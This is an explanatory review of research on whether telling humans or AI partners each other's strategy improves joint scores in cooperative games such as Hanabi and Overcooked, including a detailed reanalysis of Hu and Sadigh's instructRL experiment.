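# Does telling people or AI partners each other's strategy improve human-AI teamwork? Evidence from cooperative games

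## What a stated strategy is, and the games used to test it

In a cooperative game, all players share one score and win or lose together. Suppose a person plays the cooperative card game Hanabi with an AI as the only partner. Neither player can see their own cards. The AI tells the person that one of their cards is red, and the person has to decide what to do with it. One partner might give that hint only when the card is safe to play, while another might give it to mark a card worth keeping.

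Researchers can run Hanabi with or without a stated strategy, meaning any message that tells one partner how the other will play. In the first version, the person reads beforehand that the AI names a colour to mark a card worth keeping and a number to mark a card to play. In the second, the person knows the rules but nothing about the partner. The message may help the pair score more, or it may only make the person trust the AI more.

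### Hanabi

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) describes the two-player rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees their partner's hand but not their own. Together they build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

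- **Hint.** The player spends one of eight hint tokens, names a colour or a number, and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away and gets one hint token back.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it does not fit a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends when the players lose their third life or the deck runs out. Each card on the stacks is worth one point, so the maximum score is 25.

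Hanabi studies differ on how to score a team that loses all three lives. Strict scoring gives the team zero, while partial scoring lets it keep the points it had. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used partial scoring when 20 people each played one game with each of two bots. Games with the weaker bot averaged 9.15 points, although 17 of the 20 ended with all three lives lost. Under strict scoring, those 17 games would have scored zero and the average would have been at most 3.75. Hanabi scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which rule each paper used.

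Hints are the only messages the game allows about a player's own hand, and people infer far more from them than their literal content. For each card played in 425 online games between people, Fukushima and colleagues computed how likely it was to fail given only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. The extra information comes from the partner's choice of what to hint and when, which someone new to the partnership may not know how to interpret.

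### Overcooked

The second game is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, built by Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid, and nothing is hidden from either player. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game in their experiments lasted 400 time steps.

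The difficulty comes from the kitchen's layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, they have to get past each other on the way between two corners. Forced Coordination removes the collisions but divides the work so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better with a less obvious strategy, passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. In all of these kitchens, a person who misjudges their partner loses time, either by standing in the way or by fetching something the partner is already fetching.

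*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a variant with three salads on the menu. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. The cooks can make any of the three, as long as they both make the same one.

### Conventions and first meetings

The salad kitchen illustrates a convention, which is one of several equally good ways of playing together that works only if both partners follow it. Policy is the broader term for the rule, written or learned, by which a player chooses an action in each situation. Two excellent policies can still fail together if they follow different conventions.

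Self-play, the standard way to train a game-playing AI, produces this failure. The AI practises with copies of itself, and the copies settle on whatever private code works. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with the same self-play method. Each scored about 24 with its own copy, but they averaged 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, the first agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the second agent took that hint as an instruction to play its second card. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that had learned to name red or yellow to signal that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess.

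Carroll and colleagues add a reason why this is especially harmful in cooperative games. An AI trained only with copies of itself chooses moves that rely on its partner playing as it does. A partner's unexpected move then hurts both players because they share a score, whereas a chess player benefits from an opponent's mistake.

First-meeting play is play between partners who have not trained or practised together. It has two names in the literature. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero-shot coordination" only for partners trained separately with the same method, and "ad hoc teamplay" when the partner may come from anywhere. By these definitions, a person playing with an AI for the first time is engaged in ad hoc teamplay, although many papers call this zero-shot coordination.

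### Kinds of AI partner

The AI partners in these studies fall into three kinds, and the kind affects how easily anyone can state the strategy.

A hand-written partner follows rules that a programmer wrote. Three such partners, Outer, Intentional and Full, appear in the Hanabi games with people that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed. Outer plays cards it knows to be safe and gives informative hints. Intentional chooses each hint for the action it should prompt in the human. Full does the same, and also reads the human's hints as prompts for its own actions. When people played with Outer, 34.4% of the cards they played failed, compared with 14.4% with the best of the three partners, although the literal risk of the cards was about the same. An experimenter can translate such a partner's rules directly into a statement of its true strategy.

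A partner trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions raise the score. Its policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, so someone has to watch it play and describe what it does. The description may be wrong in places. Fidelity is how closely the AI's actual play matches its stated strategy.

The third kind of partner runs on a large language model. The model may choose every move from a written description of the game, or it may write a program beforehand that plays without the model. Such a partner can also accept a person's written strategy as input.

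Language-model partners have improved quickly. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 models choose Hanabi moves directly. The best, 2025 models including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Programs written by somewhat later models still coordinated poorly with unfamiliar programs. In one test in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.17 when paired with themselves and −7.50 when paired with programs from other runs of the same model.

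By November 2026 that weakness had largely gone. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked current models to write and refine programs that play Hanabi and Overcooked V2, a newer and harder set of kitchens. On one Overcooked V2 layout, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 when paired with copies of themselves but −55 when paired with separately trained agents. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with copies of themselves and 137 with each other. On all six layouts, the language-model programs beat the earlier methods when playing with unfamiliar partners.

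Chirra and colleagues also tested a stated strategy, with the AI as the reader. They gave the models the first level of the H-group conventions, a published set of hint conventions that many online Hanabi players use, and paired the resulting programs with a bot that follows them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87 points without the text and 20.25 with it, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. With bots trained on records of human games, whose play is more varied, the text made no clear difference (19.34 without it, 18.17 with it). The conventions helped an older model more with human-like bots. Dizdarević and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when its instructions included them. None of these partners was a person, but the results show that an AI of late 2026 can turn a page of written conventions into play that follows them, which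 most of the partners in the human studies could not do.

### Sorting stated strategies

Statements differ first in content. The examples in the table are invented.

| Content | In Hanabi | In Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "A number hint means: play that card." | "The AI always uses the left-hand pot." |
| Plan | "First all the 1s, then the red stack." | "Three onions, then a dish, then the counter." |
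| Next move | "The AI will now discard its oldest card." | A marker on the square the AI will enter next |
| Goal | "The AI wants to finish the blue stack." | "The AI is making the tomato and carrot salad." |
| Belief about the partner | "The AI assumes you know your second card is a 3." | "The AI expects you to fetch the next dish." |

A rule holds for the whole game, and the person has to remember it and apply it. The person doesn't have to remember a next move, but it is out of date a second later. A goal leaves the actions open, so it helps when there are three salads to choose from but does little when two cooks are about to collide in a corridor. Unlike the others, the last row describes the AI's model of the human. It is included because the AI acts on that model, and a person who finds it wrong can correct it or at least allow for it.

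The second difference is direction. The human can be told the AI's strategy, the AI can be told the human's, or both. The third is timing, since a strategy can be stated before or during play. In Hanabi, a remark during play can reveal hidden cards and so break the game. Human players normally agree on conventions beforehand, and Hengyuan Hu and Dorsa Sadigh's 2023 experiment likewise told people an AI's hint rule before play. In Overcooked nothing is secret, so a message can arrive at any moment, though the player then has to take it in while cooking. The last difference is form, which may be text, speech or a picture such as an arrow on the floor.

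These four properties vary independently. Chirra and colleagues gave the AI the H-group text, a set of written rules, before play. An arrow showing the AI's next step differs from that text in all four properties, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### What the studies measure

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams, most of them with one person and one AI. They quote a definition of such teams that asks for shared intents, shared situational awareness and trust as well as a common goal. The measures in use follow a similar list:

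- **Joint score** is the points, time or steps that the human-AI team achieves together.
- A **trust rating** is a person's questionnaire answer on how far they would rely on the partner.
- **Fluency** is how smoothly the partners' actions fit together, usually as rated by questionnaire.
- **Situation awareness** means knowing what is happening in the task, what the partner is doing and what comes next.
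- **Workload** is the effort and strain a task costs, and most studies rate it on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which asks about mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration.

Only the first of these comes from the game itself. Whether the others measure what their names promise is a question of its own.

### Players who are told nothing

Many evaluations of AI partners deliberately leave out stated strategies. Hu and colleagues tested two Hanabi bots with 20 players recruited from a board game club. The players knew the game but were not experts, and the researchers gave them no information about the bots, including their strategies and how they had been trained. People averaged 15.75 points with the bot trained to avoid private codes and 9.15 with the self-play bot.

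In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran an Overcooked study with 30 people. Ten played alone with an AI, and the other twenty formed ten teams of two people and one AI. Sheng and Paleja told participants the rules and the objective but nothing about the AI's policy. They also prohibited talking during play but did not control gestures or other nonverbal cues.

Telling players nothing about their partner's strategy makes sense for the question these researchers asked, which was how well an AI copes with strangers unaided, but it makes a low score harder to interpret. The self-play bot in the 2020 study averaged 23.99 with its own copy, so it played Hanabi very well with a partner that shared its habits. Its average of 9.15 with people may reflect habits that no person could work with, or habits that a person could have followed after reading two sentences about them. Hu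 and colleagues had no group that was told about the bot's habits, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

Some studies hint at the partner's strategy without stating it. Biswas and colleagues had 25 people settle on a salad with an AI without explicit communication. The instructions warned that the AI might prefer different recipes but did not name one, so people still had to work out from its first moves which salad it was making.

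## Why knowing a partner's strategy can raise the score, and when it cannot

In the salad kitchen, several joint policies (one policy for each player) are equally good, but partners who pick different ones fail. Stating a strategy can solve this selection problem by settling which joint policy to use. It doesn't help with selection if the partners would have picked the same one anyway.

### The selection problem in a five-ball game

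*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) isolates the problem with a small game called Say-Select. Two players, Alice and Bob, have five numbered balls, some worth +1 point and the rest −1. Only Alice can see the values. On each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or quits, which ends the game. If he picks one up, the team gets its points and the ball goes back on the table, now worth −1.

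Suppose balls 1 and 5 are worth +1. Alice says "1" and Bob picks up ball 1. She says "5" and he picks up ball 5. Every ball is now worth −1, so Alice says "5" again, and Bob quits with the team on 2 points. Alice has no word for "quit", but repeating a number works as one because a ball Bob has already picked up is worth −1, and no sensible partner would ask for it again while a good ball remained.

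The rules don't favour this convention. Alice and Bob could just as well agree that each number means the next ball up, so that "1" means ball 2 and "5" means ball 1. There are 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls, and all score equally well if both players use the same one. But if Alice uses the natural code and Bob the shifted one, he picks up ball 2 when she says "1", and the team loses a point. Ball 1 is still worth +1, so Alice may well say "1" again, and Bob quits. The team finishes on −1 instead of 2, although both players follow their own codes perfectly.

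Hu and Sadigh trained an Alice and a Bob together with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. Different training runs produced different codes, which were optimal for the pair that had learned them but not intuitive to a person. The researchers then added one sentence to Bob's training: "I should select the same number as my partner". A language model turned the sentence into a probability for each of Bob's actions, and the training favoured the more likely ones. All 10 runs then ended in the natural convention, including the repeated number as a signal to quit, which the sentence doesn't mention. The sentence was only needed to influence the choice between equally good codes, and the pair learned the rest from the ordinary reward.

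No people played Say-Select in these runs, but the same paper reports that people scored much higher with a Hanabi AI when they knew its instruction.

Many differences between players are harmless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives examples of harmful and harmless differences in the game Overcooked. An AI cook that has always received onions from its right may not react properly when a person brings them from the left. But if two teams divide the work in the same way and only walk different routes, a cook from one team can join the other without lowering the score. Sarkar and colleagues tell the two cases apart by swapping partners between separately trained teams. If the score drops, the teams' conventions clash. If it stays high, telling players about the difference would not help them.

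### What a statement is worth

A simple illustrative model, not taken from any study, shows how much a statement of the AI's convention could add to the score. The payoff is 1 if the human matches the convention and 0 otherwise. Without the statement, the human matches it with probability *p*. The statement is right with probability *q*, the human follows it with probability *f*, and taking it in lowers the payoff by *c*.

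A human who follows the statement matches with chance *q*, and one who doesn't follow it still matches with chance *p*. The expected payoff with the statement is therefore *fq* + (1 − *f*)*p* − *c*. Subtracting *p*, the payoff without it, leaves

gain = *f*(*q* − *p*) − *c*.

The table gives the gain for some invented values.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *f* | *c* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely conventions | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.355 |
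| The AI plays the obvious way | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.005 |
| The statement is often wrong | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The human can rarely apply it | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The human is very busy | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.005 |

The statement in the second row is as accurate as the one in the first, but it slightly lowers the payoff because the human would usually have guessed right without reading it. With these values of *q*, *f* and *c*, the statement lowers the payoff when *p* is above about 0.89.

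The model assumes that success depends on a single convention, that anyone who follows a wrong statement fails, and that the chance of following a statement doesn't depend on whether it is right or on what the human would have guessed. It also assumes that the AI plays the same way whatever the human does. Real games can be easier because a person who sees that a statement is wrong can stop following it. They are harder if the AI adapts too because, as Hu and Sadigh point out, the human may be adjusting to the AI while the AI is still learning how the human plays.

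A gain therefore depends on four conditions, one for each letter.

**There must be more than one sensible convention.** If there is only one, *p* is already close to 1. Practice also raises *p*, because people learn a partner's habits by watching. Stating a strategy may help in the first game but add nothing by the tenth, so an experiment with one short game per person can overstate the benefit to a team that keeps playing together.

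**The statement must be true.** If *q* is lower than *p*, the human does better by ignoring the statement. This is a real risk with partners trained by reinforcement learning, because their statements are second-hand.

**The listener must be able to act on it.** A full description of one of the strange Say-Select codes would be accurate, but almost nobody could play by it, because it would need an entry for each of the 25 pairs of numbers that Alice can say in a row. An AI can also fail to act on what it is told. Hu and Sadigh took a Hanabi agent that had finished training and gave it the instruction its partner had learned from. Its average score rose only from 21.13 to 21.30 with one partner and from 21.86 to 22.04 with another. That agent was a small network from 2023. In the 2026 tests with written Hanabi conventions, Claude Fable 5.1 gained more than five points with a partner that followed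 them.

**Players need spare attention to use what they are told about a partner's strategy.** A Hanabi player can reread a rule between turns, but an Overcooked player loses time by looking away from the pots. Whether the information is worth the attention can vary even within one game. In one Overcooked layout, predictions of the AI's moves did not help.

### Why anyone believes a partner's announcement

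The model treats *f* as a given number, but it isn't obvious that a player should believe a message. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains when such messages can carry information. If two players want exactly opposite things, the listener should ignore the speaker, because any response that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, who would then have chosen a different message. If they want the same thing, as players who share a score do, the speaker has no reason to lie, so the listener has no reason to doubt the message.

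Payoffs alone don't determine what a message means, however. Crawford notes that players could reach the same outcome with many different codes, just as Alice could use any of 120. A common language solves this problem because both players already know what the words mean, so they can use it to agree on a convention they don't yet share, such as a strategy stated in plain English. Even then, a listener can consistently ignore every message, because a speaker who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose messages carefully. Shared interests make it reasonable to listen, but only experiments can show whether people do.

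Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let pairs of people send non-binding messages before choosing their actions. In one type of game, the best outcome for both players required the riskier choice. Pairs always reached that outcome when both players sent messages, but sometimes missed it when only one did. In another type, which included a cooperative strategy, messages from one player made the best equilibrium more common, but messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures.

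More talk isn't always better. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, found that one speaker works better than two in a game where both players want to match but each prefers a different match. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, gives typical payoffs of 2 and 1 for one match, 1 and 2 for the other, and nothing for a mismatch. A single speaker can name an option, whereas two people who speak at once may each name their favourite. A human and an AI could have the same trouble, even with a shared score, if they simultaneously announce plans to make different salads.

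Coordinating through messages is harder in larger groups. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, put 252 people into groups of nine. In each of eight rounds, everyone chose a number from 1 to 7. Their pay depended on their own number and on either the group's median or its minimum. Each person earned $1.30 a round if all nine chose 7, but $0.70 if all nine chose 1. Coordination was easier to break in the minimum game, because a person who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if anyone else chose 1. In some groups, each person first sent a number to indicate their planned choice, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number.

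In the median game, most members were choosing 7 by the end in seven of the eight groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without. In the minimum game, this happened in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without. Most people who announced 7 in the first round then chose it, 81% in the median game and 86% in the minimum game.

The first round also fits the idea that a message helps least where people already agree. In the median game, messages raised the share who chose 7 from 29% to 54%. In the minimum game, about 80% chose 7 with or without messages, so messages had no immediate effect. They helped later, because without them a single cautious player could set off a collapse that the group never reversed. Two groups in the minimum game failed despite the messages. Many people in those groups announced 7 but chose a lower number, and the announcements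 stopped being useful.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that an announcement tells a listener nothing if the speaker would have made it anyway. In the minimum game, a player who secretly plans to choose 4 still gains if everyone else chooses 7, so this player would announce 7 too. Blume and Ortmann call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. Announcements in Say-Select meet this standard better than those in the minimum game, because an Alice who plans to use the natural code gains nothing if Bob expects the shifted one. Most statements about conventions in Hanabi or Overcooked also meet it. The people in Blume and Ortmann's groups mostly told the truth even with the minimum game's weaker incentive to be honest, which suggests that a listener in a shared-score game has good reason to trust an honest partner's message. The message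 can still be incorrect, because a partner may sincerely misdescribe its own play.

An oath can also raise belief directly. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before a coordination game with messages. Senders became more truthful, receivers trusted them more, and coordination rose by nearly 50 percent. In the model's terms, the oath raised both *q* and *f*, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

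### When interests partly conflict

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) studied talk between people and machines in repeated games of a different kind, where each player has a separate score and can sometimes gain at the other's expense. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. The study's AI, called S#, switches between ready-made strategies according to how well each is performing. At the start of a round it can send messages from a fixed list describing what its current strategy is about to do, and it considers its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy.

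In the final study, 66 volunteers played three such games with each other and with S#, through an interface that hid their partner's identity. Messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people played with each other or with S#.

We can't assume this doubling would carry over to Hanabi or Overcooked. In the games S# played, messages also had to promise, threaten and reassure, and S# sent significantly more threats than people did. Partners who share a score have no reason to cheat, so they need few such messages. People and the AI also both sent messages, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of hearing the AI's plan from the effect of proposing one to it.

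The finding that generalises better is that S# normally did what it had announced, because it derived its messages from the strategy it was about to follow. Many people broke some of their commitments or abandoned cooperation after it had been established, and they usually lost points by doing so. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people could have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had done neither. An AI that generates its statements from its own plan can therefore announce its strategy more reliably than a person, but this advantage does not extend to a neural network whose behaviour someone else has described after the fact.

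### What people already read into a hint

People's assumptions about an AI affect how often they match its convention without help, and records of Hanabi games give some evidence of this. In their September 2026 analysis, Fukushima and colleagues define the convention gap as the failure rate predicted from the literal hints and the visible cards minus the actual failure rate.

In one of their examples, hints have established that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Eight of the cards still out of sight match the hints, and three of those fit. If the hints are taken literally, playing the card has a 5 in 8 chance of failing.

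| Who played the cards | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) | Gap on uncertain cards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | +45.2 |
| People with an AI | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | +25.2 |
| Rule-based AIs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | −3.5 |

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap must average out to zero if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices convey no information beyond their literal content. Skill at reading the literal hints can't produce a gap, because the calculation already accounts for all the information in them. A lasting gap therefore means that the partner's choices conveyed extra information, but it doesn't measure how much or prove that the player understood it.

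A second comparison, closer to the player's point of view, is between the cards people played in games with each other and the cards in their hands that were safest according to the literal hints. By that literal calculation, 31.4% of the played cards should have failed, against 27.1% of the safest cards. In fact, only 5.3% of the played cards failed, while 15.6% of the safest cards would have. These players had good reasons for their choices that the literal hints don't contain. They came from an online platform whose community publishes its conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller among casual players.

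The figure for AI pairs is near zero mostly because they played cautiously. Of the cards they played, 82% were certain to fit. AI agents can also infer unstated information from a partner's actions. In one family of trained agents, each level reads more into its partner's past actions than the level below, and the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points across the levels.

People paired with an AI had a large gap overall, but not for cards that no hint had pointed to. In games between people, such cards failed 22% of the time, far below the predicted 69%. With AI partners, they failed 84% of the time, above the predicted 72%. People may have inferred something from the absence of a hint, as they might with a human partner, when the AI was not using it as a signal. The failure rate alone can't confirm this, and only 5% of the cards people played with an AI were of this kind.

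The type of AI mattered more. The gap was 24.1 points with Full and 20.2 with Intentional, which both choose hints to prompt an action, but only 6.2 with Outer, which doesn't. Cards that people played immediately in response to a hint failed about 8% of the time with Full or Intentional and 31% with Outer. The software picked the partner at random for each game, and the difference also held when the same person played with different partners, so it doesn't come from better players being paired with better partners. Two participants made over half of the plays, but the difference remained without them.

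These figures suggest that telling people their partner's strategy could help when they would otherwise misread its hints. Many people seem to treat a hint as a suggestion to play the card. With Full or Intentional, that assumption is usually right, so confirming it would add little. With Outer, it is wrong almost a third of the time, and one sentence could correct it: "My hints describe your cards and don't tell you what to play." Fukushima and colleagues analysed recorded games from a 2017 study and did not test such a sentence, so its effect on the score remains a prediction.

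## Telling players the AI's rule before a game of Hanabi

Hu and Sadigh came closest to testing the effect of telling players the AI's rule in a sentence. In 2023, they trained Hanabi agents to follow a short written rule about hints and asked ten people to play with them. People scored 18.70 points on average when they had read the agent's rule and 7.80 when they had not. This is the most direct evidence so far that a stated strategy can raise the joint score in Hanabi, but it comes from only 30 games.

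### Two jobs for a hint

In Hanabi, a hint can mean that a player should play a card or keep it. Suppose a player holds the last red 3 while the red stack is still at 1. Their partner says "red" to stop them from discarding it. If the player takes the hint as a request to play the card, they will play it before the red 2 is down. The team then loses a life and the last red 3, so the red stack can never get past 2.

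Experienced players often prevent this by giving each kind of hint one meaning. In the colour-based strategy, naming a colour means "play this card" and naming a number means "keep it". The rank-based strategy swaps these meanings (players call a card's number its rank). Hu and Sadigh consider both strategies equally reasonable, so someone playing with a stranger has to guess which one their partner uses.

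### From an instruction to a policy

They used their method, instructRL, as in Say-Select, but with a longer instruction. In the colour version, if the partner names the colour of some of the agent's cards, the agent "should 'play' those specific cards". If the partner does anything else, the agent "may 'hint color'" to its partner. The rank version swaps the words "color" and "rank".

OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 judged which actions fit the instruction. It answered yes-or-no questions rather than choosing moves, because it couldn't play Hanabi well. One question, for example, was whether the agent should play the card in position A when the partner has just said that this card is red. Each question contained the instruction, the partner's last move and one possible action, but not the stacks, the earlier hints or the partner's cards. An action scored 1 if GPT-3.5 gave "yes" a higher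 probability than "no", and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected all 3,852 answers for each instruction before training began.

A standard formula, the softmax, then turned the scores into a probability *L* for each action. An action that scored 1 became about 2.7 times as likely as one that scored 0. These probabilities entered Q-learning, which updates its estimates as follows:

*Q*(*τ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ← *r*ₜ + *γ* *Q*(*τ*ₜ₊₁, *a*′),

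where *a*′ is the action *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*τ*ₜ₊₁, *a*) + *λ* log *L*(*τ*ₜ₊₁, *a*).

- *τ*ₜ is everything the player has seen and done up to turn *t*.
- *a*ₜ is the action the player takes on that turn, and *r*ₜ is the reward it brings at once.
- *Q* is the agent's estimate of the total reward still to come if it takes that action.
- *γ* is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.
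- *a*′ is the action the agent expects to take on its next turn.
- *λ* sets how much the instruction counts compared with the reward.

If *λ* is zero, this is ordinary Q-learning, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimated value. The added term changes only which action the agent chooses, not the game's rewards.

The change was small. With scores of 0 and 1, log *L* is 1 higher for an action that fits the instruction than for one that doesn't. Hu and Sadigh began with *λ* at 0.15, so the agent preferred a fitting action unless another action's estimated value was at least 0.15 points higher. They halved *λ* four times during training, leaving it below 0.01 for the last fifth. The rule could persist as *λ* shrank because each agent trained with a copy of itself. Once both copies name colours only for playable cards, playing a card whose colour the partner has just named is the best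 move even without the instruction.

All the agents started from the same network, which played only cards it knew to be safe and had no special conventions. The baseline agent then went through the same training as the others, but with *λ* at zero. When playing with copies of themselves, the three agents had similar average scores of 23.96 for the baseline, 23.78 for the colour agent and 23.92 for the rank agent. Differences in their games with people therefore don't come from differences in general skill.

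The result doesn't depend much on GPT-3.5, which is now out of date. With the final instructions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as a simple hand-written program on every question, so a programmer could have trained the same agents without a language model. When the researchers tried a shorter instruction, GPT-3.5 got about 3% of the answers wrong, but the resulting agents played almost identically to the originals. People benefited from a rule short enough to read before a game, regardless of how it was translated for the agent.

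### The games with people

Each of the ten people played three games in random order: one with the baseline agent, one with an instructed agent (colour or rank) whose rule they hadn't seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its rule. Hu and Sadigh report the results for the colour and rank agents together.

| Partner | Mean score (standard error) | Games lost | Mean of finished games |
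|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 9.80 (3.35) | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed agent, rule not shown | 7.80 (3.23) | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed agent, rule shown | 18.70 (2.18) | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A team that lost all three lives scored zero, so all 78 points in the second row came from the four finished games, which averaged 19.5 points.

People did much better with agents trained to follow a simple rule, but only when they knew the rule. When they hadn't seen it, they scored slightly lower with these agents than with the baseline, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

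Showing players the rule raised the average score by 10.9 points, mostly because they lost fewer games. Five more games out of ten reached the end, which at 19.5 points each adds 9.75 points to the average. The remaining 1.15 points came from slightly higher scores in finished games. That difference could easily be chance, since only four games were finished without the rule and nine with it. The rule seems to have prevented losses like the one with the red 3, but there is little sign that it improved games that would have gone well anyway.

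Strict scoring makes preventing disasters look especially valuable. Of the older human-AI games that Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed, 57.4% ended when the players lost their third life. The average score across all the games was 7.2 points under strict scoring and 12.1 under partial scoring, so the average lost game must have had about 8.5 cards on the stacks. If the same was true of Hu and Sadigh's lost games, partial scoring would reduce the gain from 10.9 points to about 6.6. This is only a rough guide because the agents and players were different, but the benefit would still be large.

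### How certain the gain is

Hu and Sadigh call the scores with the rule significantly higher, but they report standard errors and no significance test. If we treat the two sets of ten games as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.9 points and a rough 95% interval of 3 to 19 points. The rule probably helped, but the benefit could be modest or very large.

The same ten people played in both conditions, so the games were not independent, and a proper analysis would compare each person's two scores. The paper doesn't list those scores, but the totals for lost games leave only two possibilities. Six people lost without the rule and one lost with it. If that person lost both games, five people did better with the rule and none did worse, and an exact paired test gives *p* = 0.06. If that person lost only the game with the rule, six did better and one did worse, and *p* is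 0.13. The fall in lost games is striking, but in both cases it is not significant on its own at the usual 0.05 threshold.

Playing the games in random order spreads the benefit of practice across the conditions, but a rule from one game can still affect the next. Someone who had just read that a colour hint means "play" might then meet the rank agent, see no rule, and assume that the colour rule still applied. That would lower scores in the games without a rule and make the benefit of telling players the rule look bigger. Comparing only first games would avoid this, but it would leave about three people in each condition.

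### What the players learned from the rule

People could learn two things from the rule. It was written from the agent's point of view, so it described how the agent would react to their hints, and therefore how to give them. Because both copies of the agent had followed the same rule in training, people could also work out what the agent's own hints meant. Either one could account for the drop in lost games, since the team loses a life whichever player makes a failed play. A person who learned to name colours only for playable cards would save lives even without understanding the agent's hints any better.

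Hu and Sadigh don't report which player made the failed plays. If people made most of the extra mistakes in the games without the rule, the rule probably helped because people understood the agent better. If the agent made most of them, the rule probably helped because people gave the agent better hints. In that case, advice such as "name a colour only when the card is playable" would be enough, even if it didn't mention the AI.

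The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading a text from the effect of having a partner with a clear rule. The games in which people weren't told the rule show that having such a partner isn't enough. But nobody read a description of the baseline agent, which used both kinds of hint to mark playable cards. One sentence, "If I point out a card, by colour or by number, play it", would have described much of its play. Reading this might have helped just as much, in which case no special training would be needed. Any advice that made people use hints consistently could even have produced some of the gain. Testing this would take a comparison group that read a similar text with no information about the agent.

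### Whether the agents followed their rules

To check whether the agents followed their rules, Hu and Sadigh recorded 1,000 games between copies of each agent and counted which actions followed which. The instructed agents strongly favoured the kind of hint named in their rule. The researchers also checked what information each agent had about the cards it played, because an agent could give the right kind of hint and still play cards unrelated to the hints it received. All the agents had some information about the card they played at least 98% of the time, and the instructed agents relied much more on the kind of hint in their rule.

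These counts show that the rule described the agents' main habit in games between copies. They are weaker evidence about games with people, whose unusual hints could lead an agent into situations that were rare in training. Players agreed that the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction, with an average rating of 6.00 on a scale from 1 to 7 (standard error 0.24). This supports the counts, though people who have read a rule may notice moves that fit it more than moves that don't.

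The rule was also incomplete. All the agents concentrated on hinting and playing the newest card in a hand, a habit the instructions don't mention. Shared habits like this may explain why the baseline agent, without the instructions, averaged more than 21 points with each instructed agent. People without the rule averaged 7.80, and even with it they scored about three points below the baseline agent. A second sentence about the newest card might have narrowed that gap.

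People rated their agreement that the rule helped them collaborate at 6.20 out of 7 (standard error 0.31). They also found the instructed agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy when they had seen the rule. Joint scores were also higher with the rule, and nine of the ten games with it reached the end, compared with four of the ten without it. People tend to trust a partner they have just done well with, so we can't tell whether the rule raised trust directly.

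### Later studies and shared conventions

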